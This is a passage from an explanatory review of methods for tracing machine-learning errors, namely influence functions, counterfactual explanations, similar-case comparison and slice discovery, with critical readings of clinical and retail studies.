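Here *z* is a training example, *z*<sub>test</sub> is the misjudged case with its true label, *L* is the loss and θ̂ is the vector of the trained model's parameters. The gradients *g*<sub>*z*</sub> and *g*<sub>test</sub> list how fast *L* changes on these two cases as each parameter increases. The last term in the formula gives the direction in which the training example pushes the parameters. The middle term is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists that push. The first term measures how the loss on the misjudged case responds to the resulting change. If 𝓘 is positive, giving *z* more weight would raise that loss, so *z* is harmful for this case. Removing *z* from a training set of *n* examples changes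 the loss on this case by roughly −𝓘/*n*.

A simplified version of the hospital-readmission test described earlier can be worked out by hand. Koh and Liang left only four young children in the training data, three of whom were readmitted. Suppose a model predicts these four children's readmission rate, 75%, for every child. If a new child is not readmitted, the squared loss is 0.75², or about 0.56.

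| Training child removed | Influence | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three who were readmitted | +0.375 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| The one who was not | −1.125 | +0.28 | +0.44 |

The estimates have the right signs and the right order, but they are too small. The formula assumes a very slight change to the training data, and removing one child in four is a large change.

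The real model was a logistic regression with 127 features, trained on 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals. The pattern was the same: the three readmitted children in the training data were harmful to the prediction for the misclassified child, and the fourth was helpful. The model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child. A variant of the formula that measures the effect of changing a training example's inputs did identify that feature.

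All four records were correct, though. The fault was that the 20 other children were missing from the training data, and a ranking of training examples can't include missing ones. A reader would have to notice that the top four were all children, and then ask why so few children had so much influence.

Attributing an error to training data produces a list of harmful examples even when the error happened by chance. For the missed patient on the invented ward, these would probably be earlier patients with similar breathing and oxygen levels who went home, because the model correctly learned from them that such patients usually recover. Deleting their records would improve the prediction for this man but make the model worse for others like him.

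### When the estimates are unreliable

The formula assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest possible training loss and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with the usual safeguards meets both assumptions, but neural networks generally don't. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a network that violated both. The formula's estimates for the 100 most influential examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

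Larger tests were less favourable. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) finds that the estimates are generally accurate for linear models, but that their accuracy in neural networks depends strongly on the network's depth, width and regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines those experiments and questions how researchers check the estimates.

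*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) confirms that influence estimates often match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks, but finds that they match another quantity much better. This is roughly how much the loss would change if a developer adjusted the finished model to give one example less weight while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. The estimates may therefore still help find suspicious records, but they are weak evidence that a misclassified patient would have been classified correctly without a certain record in the training data.

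Anyone using the formula on a large network also has to approximate it, because even with 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards, the full Hessian would have about 120 trillion entries. Measuring the effect of a group of training examples is also difficult. Koh and Liang left open how to do this for all the patients from one hospital, which is often what an investigator wants to know.

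### Medical images in 2025 and 2026

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested whether influence functions can trace misclassified chest X-rays to wrong training labels. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. They then calculated each training scan's average contribution to the loss on the misclassified test scans.

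In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, one threshold flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. On the X-rays, scans with wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled scans had high scores too. The researchers suggest this may be partly because their approximation used only the network's last layer.

They also show the ten most harmful training scans for one misclassified X-ray, three of which had wrong labels. They consider this significant because only 20% of the training scans had wrong labels. But at that rate, ten scans picked at random would include at least three mislabelled ones about a third of the time. The true share must have been lower than 20%, since they changed only positive labels. If half the scans were positive, it was about 10%, and three or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. One example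 is weak evidence either way. A radiologist checking the ten scans would have found seven with their original labels, although some of the ten had odd patterns or artifacts that might be worth checking.

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a hospital would care about, the change in the overall misclassification rate when a given example is added to the training data. Its test data include X-rays of patients with suspected pneumonia. The paper mainly examines which kinds of examples are influential, rather than explaining particular diagnostic errors.

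A simpler way of tracing errors has given a clearer clinical result. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines large networks trained to turn images of tissue into lists of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. To classify a small piece of tissue, the study finds the training images most similar to it and picks their most common cancer type. When the answer is wrong, the images responsible are the similar ones with the wrong cancer type, so nobody has to estimate their influence.

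For every network in the study, a disproportionate share of these misleading images came from the same hospital as the misclassified tissue. If the networks ignored differences between hospitals, the images would have come from all the hospitals at random. The networks were apparently matching images partly by features that vary between hospitals, which could include staining or scanning, and this contributed to the wrong diagnoses. The exact tracing works only for classifiers that compare a case directly with stored examples, so investigators would have to rely on estimates for most clinical models.

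Loss attribution seems to have been used less on clinical errors. The recent studies of dementia, diabetes and ovarian cancer described earlier all had the labels required for it, but explained the predictions instead. With 309 patients, the ovarian cancer study could have averaged each tumour marker's loss attribution over all patients with similar blood results, whether their masses were cancerous or benign. A positive average would have been a reason to suspect that the model was misusing the marker. The smaller SHAP values in the missed cancers could not show this.

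## Asking what would have made the prediction right

Loss attribution and influence functions trace a wrong prediction to features or training examples. A counterfactual explanation can instead identify a change to the case that would have led the model to the right answer.

### Choosing the right answer as the target

An ordinary counterfactual only has to change the model's output. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) describes a rejected credit card applicant whom the model would have approved at age 28 instead of 20 and with a salary of $4,000 instead of $1,200. The paper's definition requires the original and changed cases to be on opposite sides of the decision threshold, whether or not the refusal was a mistake.

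An error explanation needs a stricter target, which is the true class for a model that chooses between classes, or any value acceptably close to the true one for a model that predicts a number. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) applies this to models that recognise attributes in an input and then predict the class from them. When a prediction is wrong, the method searches for the attribute readings that would have made the true class most probable.

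When a model has only two possible outputs, asking for the correct output instead of just a different one changes nothing, because the only alternative to a wrong prediction is the right one. For the missed patient on the invented ward, the counterfactual is still a respiratory rate of 33, which would have brought his score to the 30% threshold. The man with identical inputs who went home would get the same counterfactual, although the change would turn his correct prediction into a false alarm. The correct label makes more difference when there are many classes or when the model predicts a number.

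### Large errors in sales forecasts

Lucic and colleagues developed a method of this kind, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions, for the sales forecasts described earlier, where LIME had picked out almost the same features for good and bad forecasts. It assumes that large errors come from unusual input values. As before, an error is large if it exceeds the upper quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. If a quarter of the forecasts are off by less than €20,000 and three quarters by less than €60,000, the threshold is 60,000 + 1.5 × 40,000, or €120,000.

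For each forecast with a large error, the method works as follows:

1. LIME selects the five features that matter most to the forecast.
2. For each of these features, the method finds the normal range among cases with reasonable forecasts, using the same quartile rule to exclude outliers.
3. It draws 10,000 random values from that range and puts each one into the store's record in place of the real value, leaving the other inputs alone.
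4. It runs the model on every altered record and keeps those whose forecast is within the error threshold of the store's actual sales.
5. The "reasonable range" for the feature runs from one standard deviation below the mean of the kept values to one above it.

The explanation also states whether the forecast rises or falls with each feature. In the paper's example, it rises with all five:

| Feature | Store's value | Reasonable range |
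|---|---|---|
| Total contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140 to 6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290 to 15,322 |
| Number of transactions | 97,332 | 51,219 to 75,600 |
| Total headcount | 226 | 95 to 153 |
| Floor surface | 2,014 | 972 to 1,725 |

Every value is above its range, so the forecast was presumably too high. But most of these features reflect the size of the store, so the table may contain one finding rather than five. Large stores are also more likely to exceed an error threshold set as an amount of money, because the same percentage error is a larger sum for them.

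The fourth step changes the store's inputs but compares the new forecast with the real store's sales. A store with a third fewer contract hours would probably have sold less, so the new forecast might be just as wrong for the altered store. The ranges show which inputs would have led the model to output roughly the right figure, not when its forecasts are accurate. The ward patient's counterfactual has the same limitation, because a man breathing 33 times a minute would have had a different chance of needing intensive care.

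To check their assumption about unusual values, Lucic and colleagues ran the method on the whole test set. All five features were out of range in 48% of the large errors, but also in 24% of the reasonable forecasts. Since only 4% of the 12,239 forecasts had large errors, the approximate numbers are:

| | Large error | Reasonable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All five features out of range | 235 | 2,820 |
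| At least one feature in range | 255 | 8,930 |

A forecast with all five features out of range therefore had about an 8% chance of a large error, compared with 3% for the others. The pattern is a warning sign but a weak explanation, because it also fits thousands of forecasts that turned out fine and is absent from half of the large errors. The ranges may be too narrow. If the kept values are spread evenly, about four in ten lie more than one standard deviation from their mean, so the method would class as unreasonable many values it had found acceptable.

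### What the explanations did for users

Lucic and colleagues tested the explanations on 75 people from the retailer Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam. Everyone saw a short tutorial, a plot of predicted against actual sales, and a chart showing how often large errors occurred. The 44 people in the treatment group then received tables like the one above. In two tasks, they used a table to judge whether a forecast would have a large error, and 84.1% answered correctly each time. In a third, they had to say how the inputs should change to produce a reasonable forecast, and 75.0% were right. (The paper's conclusion gives slightly different figures, 84.5% and 76.2%.)

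These scores show that most people could read the tables. They are weaker evidence that people understood the errors, because someone could do the first two tasks by checking whether the values were inside their ranges. On the full test set, a person who predicted a large error whenever all five values were out of range would be wrong about 92% of the time.

The 31 people in the control group saw inputs and outcomes without an explanation. By the end, the treatment group agreed significantly more than the control group that they understood why the model makes large errors. The effect held for both company staff and university researchers but was stronger among the researchers. The treatment and control groups did not differ significantly in whether they trusted the model, would support using it, or thought its outputs mostly reasonable. Unchanged trust is not necessarily a failure, since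 the explanations gave people no reason to think the model was more or less accurate than the plot had already shown.

The study's design limits what it can show about understanding. The researchers recruited the treatment group first and the control group later, instead of assigning people at random, although the groups' initial attitudes did not differ significantly. They did not test a rival explanation, so any table about the errors might have had the same effect. Participants also rated their own understanding. The control group had just answered questions about whether they had enough information to tell why a forecast went wrong, which may have made them feel they understood less.

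The setting was also easier than a hospital because retail staff knew the input features well and the true sales figure arrived within weeks. A hospital could use the same method for predictions of a number such as length of stay, but clinicians might respond differently to the explanations.

### Adding and removing concepts in images

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) search for concepts, such as stripes or blur, whose addition or removal would correct the prediction, rather than for changes to single pixels, which would tell a doctor very little. As in TCAV, each concept corresponds to a direction, called its concept vector, in one layer of the network (here, a late one). They started with 170 concepts, usually with 100 images that contained the concept and 100 that did not. They discarded two concepts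 whose vectors separated the two sets of images with less than 70% accuracy.

The method splits the network at that layer. The lower part, *b*, turns an image *x* into a list of numbers, and the upper part, *t*, turns this list into class probabilities. The search is for the amounts *w* of each concept that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \ell\bigl(t(b(x) + w\tilde{C}),\, y\bigr) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert w\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}$$

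The rows of *C̃* are the concept vectors, scaled so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept seen in the example images. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the true class *y* a high probability, and the two penalties, weighted by α and β, favour small changes to few concepts. In the paper's example, a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog. A positive amount for stripes means adding stripes would make "zebra" more probable, and a negative amount for polka dots means removing them would too.

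The limits on *w* keep the changes realistic. The search can't add a concept that the image already contains, remove one that it lacks, or go beyond the largest amount in the examples. Abid and colleagues trained a model on pictures of dogs that always appeared with either water or a bed. A simpler version of the method without these limits listed missing water as a reason for an error even when the picture contained water.

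To test the method, they trained 20 models to recognise five kinds of animal and planted one shortcut in each model. For one model, every training picture of a dog contained snow. They then gave the method misclassified pictures of dogs without snow and checked whether snow was among its top three concepts. The table gives averages over the 20 models.

| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Median rank |
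|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 1.85 |
| Simpler version, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

CoCoX is an earlier method that also explains predictions with concepts. Its published code did not include the algorithm, so Abid and colleagues wrote their own version and changed parts of it, which may account for some of their method's lead over CoCoX. The simpler version of their method did almost as well as the full one, so most of the lead doesn't come from searching over all the concepts together.

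They also ran the method on a control model trained on random pictures. The planted concept usually stayed out of the top three, but water appeared there for 66% of the misclassified birds, and horses appeared there for 50% of the misclassified dogs. Birds often appear near water in ordinary photographs, so the control model may have learned that link by itself. The method found most of the shortcuts once about 20% of the class's training pictures contained the concept.

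### Skin conditions and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues then applied the method to a model that chooses among 114 skin conditions and is right 20% of the time. They added eight concepts relevant to skin images, including dark skin, blur and hair. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate tones and 24 of dark skin. In 23 of 24 errors on dark skin, the method listed dark skin among the three concepts whose removal would help most. For other images it listed blur, hair or too little zoom, and a dermatologist considered these explanations plausible.

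The imbalance in the training data is a good reason to doubt the model's performance on dark skin. However, the model was wrong about four out of five images overall, so it would probably have misdiagnosed many of these patients whatever their skin tone. Comparing its error rates for the same condition on light and dark skin would show how much skin tone mattered. The researchers set aside a random 20% of the images for testing, which should have included only about six dark-skin images of this condition. Some of the 24 errors may therefore be on training images.

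The third test used a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its training images, from the US National Institutes of Health, were all frontal views, but the test images from Stanford included side views. In all 150 randomly chosen errors on side views, removing the concept "lateral view" would have helped most.

The method identified a real gap in the training data, but it may not distinguish the errors from the correct predictions. Suppose the last step of a two-class model is a weighted sum and the concept vectors apply just before it, as in the researchers' main experiments. Removing a concept then moves the score in the same direction for every image, so it can correct missed cases or false alarms but not both. The ranking of concepts is also the same for every missed case, unless the validity limits exclude some concepts. If the X-ray model worked this way,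 the 150 explanations are nearly identical, and side views with the same label that the model classified correctly would get the same ranking.

The method also changes numbers inside the network, so it produces no altered X-ray that people could check for plausibility. Two newer approaches do generate an image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users switch concepts on and off while an image generator redraws the relevant regions and accounts for correlations between features. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the classifier itself to turn "healthy" images into "diseased" ones, so that clinicians can study how a model fails. The paper leaves the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

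### Many repairs for one error

A change that corrects a prediction is not necessarily the cause of the error, partly because most errors can be corrected in many ways. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, look for changes that move a misclassified case to its true class and are easy to understand. Their method penalises changing two features together if they are only weakly correlated. For example, it penalises changing two unrelated measurements more than changing systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which usually rise and fall together.

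On breast cancer data with 30 features, the corrections produced by Kuriabov and colleagues' method changed 7.5 features on average. When they penalised only the distance from the original case, the corrections changed 28.2. Both versions corrected errors by the same classifier, so the number of features in the explanation depended on the penalty and not on the model. They also report that their method's corrections are more coherent, but they measure coherence with the same table of correlations that the method's penalty uses, which favours their method.

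They also give an example from insurance, in which a model estimated a customer's probability of buying a policy at 0.43. Their method raised it to 0.50 by changing three features, mainly relationship status. A rival method had to change eight, including indicators of social class. The first explanation might make a reader worry about the model's use of relationship status, and the second about its use of social class. Both sets of changes bring the model's output to the same value, so we can't use that output to tell which explanation is better.

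In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tried to list all the repairs instead of choosing one. They erased concepts from a network's internal description of an image and recorded every minimal set whose erasure changed the prediction. For satellite images of lakes that one network mistook for pasture, they found several hundred such sets per image on average under some versions of the method, though the number ranged from about 10 to about 1,300 depending on how they erased concepts and searched. Their definition only requires the prediction to change, so erasing some of these sets may replace one wrong class with another.

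Pooling the explanations made them more manageable. In most of the groups of images that Canizales and colleagues examined, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, and the most common ones usually recurred in images they had held back. Some common explanations were still strange. For lakes mistaken for forest, the top five included one that combined smoke, rat and duck. The researchers suggest that some odd concepts may come from the way they translate between networks rather than from the model's own reasoning, so a concept that recurs across many errors is not necessarily one the model uses.

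### Missing and overlapping concepts

A search can only return concepts that are in its list. Abid and colleagues repeated their animal experiment after deleting the planted concept from the list. The highest-ranked concepts were then:

| Planted shortcut | Top concepts when it was missing from the list |
|---|---|
| Dogs with beds | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dogs with snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
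| Elephants with buildings | Horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

The researchers say the method hints at the missing concept in almost all scenarios. This is true of the bed, but few people would guess "building" from the third list. The user also gets no warning that the right answer is missing.

Substitutes appear because concept vectors overlap. Suppose one unit of snow raises the model's log-odds for "dog" by 3, and one unit of mountain raises it by 2 because mountains and snow often appear together. Raising the log-odds by 2 takes two thirds of a unit of snow or a full unit of mountain. The penalty favors snow because it requires the smaller change, but if snow isn't in the list, the search will return mountain. The skin model's explanations sometimes included "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because these concepts resemble certain skin textures. Abid and colleagues say that users can easily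 discard such concepts, but a user who discards whatever looks irrelevant could also discard a shortcut the model really uses.

### When a repair points to the cause

Even when the list contains the right concept, the model's reliance on it may not have caused a particular error. In the animal experiment, accuracy averaged over the 20 models was 82% on pictures with the planted concept and 50% on pictures without it. As a rough estimate, adding the concept to the pictures that lacked it might have reduced the errors from 50 to 18 per 100 pictures. This suggests that more than a third of these errors would have occurred even with the concept present, yet the method put the planted concept in its top three for 95% of these errors.

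The model that associated elephants with buildings is an extreme case. It was right about 82% of the pictures with buildings and 72% of those without. So about 18 of every 28 errors on pictures without buildings would probably have happened even with a building in the picture, but the method listed "building" for every error. These estimates are uncertain, because each accuracy figure comes from only 50 pictures and the two groups contain different pictures. Still, they suggest that the method is better at finding what a model relies on than at identifying which errors result from it.

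Changing an input can correct a prediction even when the error was due to chance. If the ward patient's true risk was 12%, the model made no mistake that anyone could fix, but a respiratory rate of 33 would still have set off the alarm. He was breathing 24 times a minute, and the model was right to score him lower than someone breathing 33 times. Changing the rate to 33 would reveal a fault only if the nurse had miscounted.

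A repair is more informative when it changes something that shouldn't matter. Delzer and Bender show a counterfactual for a smile detector in which the face stays the same but a watermark becomes more visible. A watermark has nothing to do with smiling, so the model may have learned a shortcut. The same reasoning applies to snow in pictures of dogs.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make a similar point about decisions that people want to challenge. In one example, a hiring model rejects an applicant, Kenji, but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. A method that returns the smallest change might report only the extra year, although the effect of his race gives him a better reason to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number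 of their own "what if" questions, with help from a trained case worker.

In another of their examples, a model uses a feature that it handles properly in general. It predicts that a vegan man, Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would have a lower risk if he were not vegan. The model has learned that vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. The counterfactual helps expose the error only to someone who knows about both his condition and the link between diet and iron.

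Huang and Grote also consider a bank that refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is out of date. A counterfactual might reveal this error, but only if it is about her debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank should simply ask her to check the record. Likewise, recounting the ward patient's breaths would test for a miscount better than any counterfactual.

In these examples, people use what they know about the case in place of the label. The automated methods lack that knowledge, so they need the label. Lucic and colleagues state that they explain errors only in hindsight, and the concept method needs the true class before it can start searching. If the label is wrong, both methods will search for changes that make the model predict the wrong label.

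A hospital could test a proposed repair by making the change in practice. For example, the explanations for many patients the model missed may suggest that a lactate result would have raised their scores enough to flag them. The hospital could order the test for the next few hundred patients who lack a lactate result, score each patient with and without it, and compare both scores with the patient's outcome. Each altered record would then describe a real patient with a known outcome instead of a hypothetical one.

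### Comparing an error with similar past cases

An investigator can look up real cases instead of inventing an altered one. Güzey, Uçar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence* for two models that detect serious infection or bowel disease in premature babies. They had data on 48 infants, half of them ill. Among the test infants, both models identified every ill baby, but one wrongly flagged 29% of the healthy babies and the other 43%.

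Heart rate and oxygen patterns depend on a baby's maturity as well as on illness, so for each baby the researchers found the ten most similar infants by gestational age, age since birth, weight and sex. They plotted these infants' values for one of the models' most important vital-sign measures, coloured each point by whether the infant had been ill, and drew a line by hand between the two groups. A clinician can then see which side of the line the new baby is on.

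Güzey and colleagues demonstrated this on three randomly chosen babies. Both models had wrongly flagged the first and correctly flagged the second, while only one had wrongly flagged the third. The plots suggested the correct answer for all three. But they knew the correct answers when they drew the lines, and three babies are enough only for a proof of concept. The approach needs outcomes for earlier babies but not for the new one, so a clinician could use it before the diagnosis is certain. In effect, it is a second prediction based on ten infants, and if it differs from the model's, the clinician still has to decide which to believe.

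Similar cases can also help to explain a known error. Bilgin and Gunestas, in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, take the training cases closest to a misclassified one and run the model on them. They interpret each neighbour as follows:

| Neighbour's true class | Model's prediction for the neighbour | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the misclassified case | Correct | The model fits such cases well, and the error is unexpected |
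| Same | Wrong | The model may fit such cases poorly |
| Different | Correct | If most neighbours are like this, the case is probably an outlier or near a boundary |
| Different | Wrong in the same way | The model treats the case like its neighbours, and it may be an outlier |
| Different | Wrong in another way | No clue |

They tried this on a small dataset of iris flowers, where the model misclassified two of 50 test flowers. Most of their 11 nearest neighbours belonged to a different species and the model classified them correctly, which suggested that the two were borderline cases. A plot of one of the two flowers confirmed that it lay between two species. They also applied the method to small photographs, but neither dataset resembles clinical data.

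On the invented ward, a reviewer could look up the 11 past patients most similar to the man the model missed. If the model had cleared all 11 and only one went to intensive care, that would be about the number expected at a 12% risk, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect a fault. If five did, the model probably underestimates the risk for such patients, since five or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time at a true risk of 12%. A counterfactual would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

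The answer depends on what counts as similar. Güzey and colleagues used clinical knowledge to define similarity. For photographs, Bilgin and Gunestas compared the network's internal features, because comparing raw pixels matched a picture of a cat with a deer and two birds. Internal features worked better for the cat, but they could hide some of the model's faults. If a model doesn't use an important warning sign, its internal features may not reflect that sign, so patients with and without it could count as similar.

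## Finding groups of cases on which a model fails

A reviewer can compare a patient the model missed with the most similar past patients to see whether the model often errs on that group, but only after someone has noticed the error. Developers would rather find such groups in advance, including ones nobody has thought to check.

### Failures behind a good average

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe how a single label can cover several kinds of case. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and subsolid tumours. They call the presence of unrecognised subgroups like these in the data hidden stratification. A model can then do well on the common kind and badly on a rare one, while its average performance mostly reflects the common kind.

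Researchers examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain, and the researchers measured the model's performance separately on images with and without one.

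| | All | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Positive predictive value | not given | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Drains were visible in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Finding untreated patients matters most, because pneumothorax can be fatal without treatment.

A model can also fail on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. One hip-fracture model had an area under the curve of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the 643 fractures but, based on the published rates, about 7 of the 12 that the model missed.

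Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases, but they will miss any group they don't think of. Someone can read through the errors, as the radiologist did, but has to notice the pattern. An algorithm can also sort the cases into clusters and compare the clusters' error rates. When the researchers clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same procedure did not usefully separate the images in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

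Hospital records already contain some groupings, such as age and sex, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which models fail don't always match the information developers have. The error trees described earlier split patients by recorded features, so they can't find a group defined by something visible only in the image.

### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery methods search for error slices automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of cases that is coherent enough for people to interpret and whose average loss exceeds the average over all cases by more than a chosen margin. The search needs labelled cases that the model was not trained on, because a deep network usually makes too few errors on its training data for them to be very informative.

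Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) developed Domino, a method that later work has often built on. It starts with a separate network, trained on pairs of images and text, that turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. An image and a fitting description get similar embeddings. For photographs, the researchers used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million such pairs. For chest X-rays, they trained networks on images and radiologists' reports.

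Domino then groups the cases by embedding, label and prediction together. It fits a mixture model, which treats each case as coming from one of several clusters, by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the embedding of case *i*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is its label and *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the audited model's prediction. *P*(*S*<sub>*j*</sub>) is the share of cases in cluster *j*. The other factors measure how typical the case's embedding, label and prediction are of that cluster. The weight γ controls how much the label and prediction matter compared with the embedding.

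Suppose the model misses a pneumothorax in an image whose embedding lies between two equally large clusters of pneumothorax images, and fits the first cluster three times as well as the second. The model predicts "no pneumothorax" for 10% of the images in the first cluster and 80% of those in the second.

| Weight γ | Probability that the case belongs to the second cluster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
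| 1 | 73% |
| 10 | more than 99.9999% |

With γ = 0, the method groups the image by appearance alone. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the error determines the image's cluster unless the embedding very strongly favours the first cluster. A high weight is therefore more likely to produce clusters full of errors that have little in common, and a low weight to produce clusters of similar images that the model may classify well. They advise users to lower the weight if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the model performs well on them.

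The software fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which the predictions differ most from the labels. To describe a cluster, it averages the embeddings of the cluster's images and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. The subtraction removes what the whole class shares, so that a cluster of pneumothoraces isn't just described as "pneumothorax". The software then picks, from thousands of phrases, the one whose embedding best matches this difference.

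Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known group of cases on which the model did badly. The group was rare in the training data, lacked a feature the model could use as a shortcut, or had many wrong labels. Domino found the group in 36% of settings, while earlier methods found it in no more than 23%. For photographs, Domino's top phrase describing the group was its name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of fault.

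Domino thus missed the known group in most settings, though it may sometimes have found another real weakness instead. Its developers warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. In photographs with a planted shortcut, the much simpler method of sorting images by their true and predicted class did better. If a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, it will miss most cases without drains. Those cases will then be among the false negatives, where the radiologist found them.

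### Three planted faults in chest X-rays

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use radiology reports and metadata, such as the recorded view, as well as images. They planted three faults in chest X-ray models:

- For the shortcut, supporting devices such as tubes appeared mostly in training images without pneumothorax.
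- For the rare group, only 2% of the training images showing an enlarged heart were side views.
- For the wrong labels, they changed 30% of the positive labels on frontal images in a model that detects whether an X-ray has any finding.

Each setup had 100 bootstrap iterations, each with a new model and a fresh resample of 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The affected group made up 20% of every test set. The table shows the average percentage of the ten images most typical of a slice that came from this group. The baseline is the group's percentage of all misclassified images, without any clustering.

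| Input to the clustering | Shortcut | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report only | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
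| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Adding more kinds of input didn't reliably help. Using all three was never best, and metadata alone did best on the rare group because the metadata record the view directly. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the method returned up to five slices per run and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted group. An auditor who didn't know which group had been planted couldn't make that choice.

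The results for wrong labels were weak. Liu and colleagues write that half of the inputs beat the baseline, but only three of the seven in their table do. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. They attribute this to the small number of affected images, because wrong labels also increased errors on other images, which dominated the clusters. All the inputs did better when the affected group made up 30% of the test set. Some improvement was inevitable, because even ten images picked at random would then include more of the group.

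The method describes a slice using words that are more prominent in the slice's reports and metadata than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. For the shortcut it returned words such as "tube" and "line", and for the rare group it returned "lateral". For the wrong labels it returned "portable". Liu and colleagues explain that portable X-rays are taken from the front, so the word points towards the affected images. The baseline analysis returned only "normal".

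But the portable machine had not caused the errors. The researchers had changed labels on frontal images, whichever machine took them. Suppose a hospital found these error rates:

| Type of X-ray | Images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal, portable machine | 100 | 30 |
| Frontal, fixed machine | 100 | 30 |
| Side view, fixed machine | 100 | 10 |

The model is wrong about 30% of the portable images and 20% of the others, so portable images would be overrepresented among the errors. But the machine makes no difference among frontal images, so the errors would remain if the hospital replaced its portable machine. Comparing portable and fixed frontal images would rule out the machine as the cause, but someone would still have to check the training labels to find out why the errors occur in frontal images.

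### Faults that an embedding may leave out

Clustering can't separate images by a property that their embeddings don't reflect. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that this is a serious limitation. Deep networks learn to ignore variations that don't matter for their task, so their embeddings may suppress the irregularities that cause errors.

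Some of the Domino results support this argument. In photographs, clustering on the audited model's own features was nearly 15 percentage points less accurate at identifying the planted groups than clustering on embeddings from separately trained networks. The gap was much smaller for shortcuts, presumably because a model has to represent a feature to rely on it.

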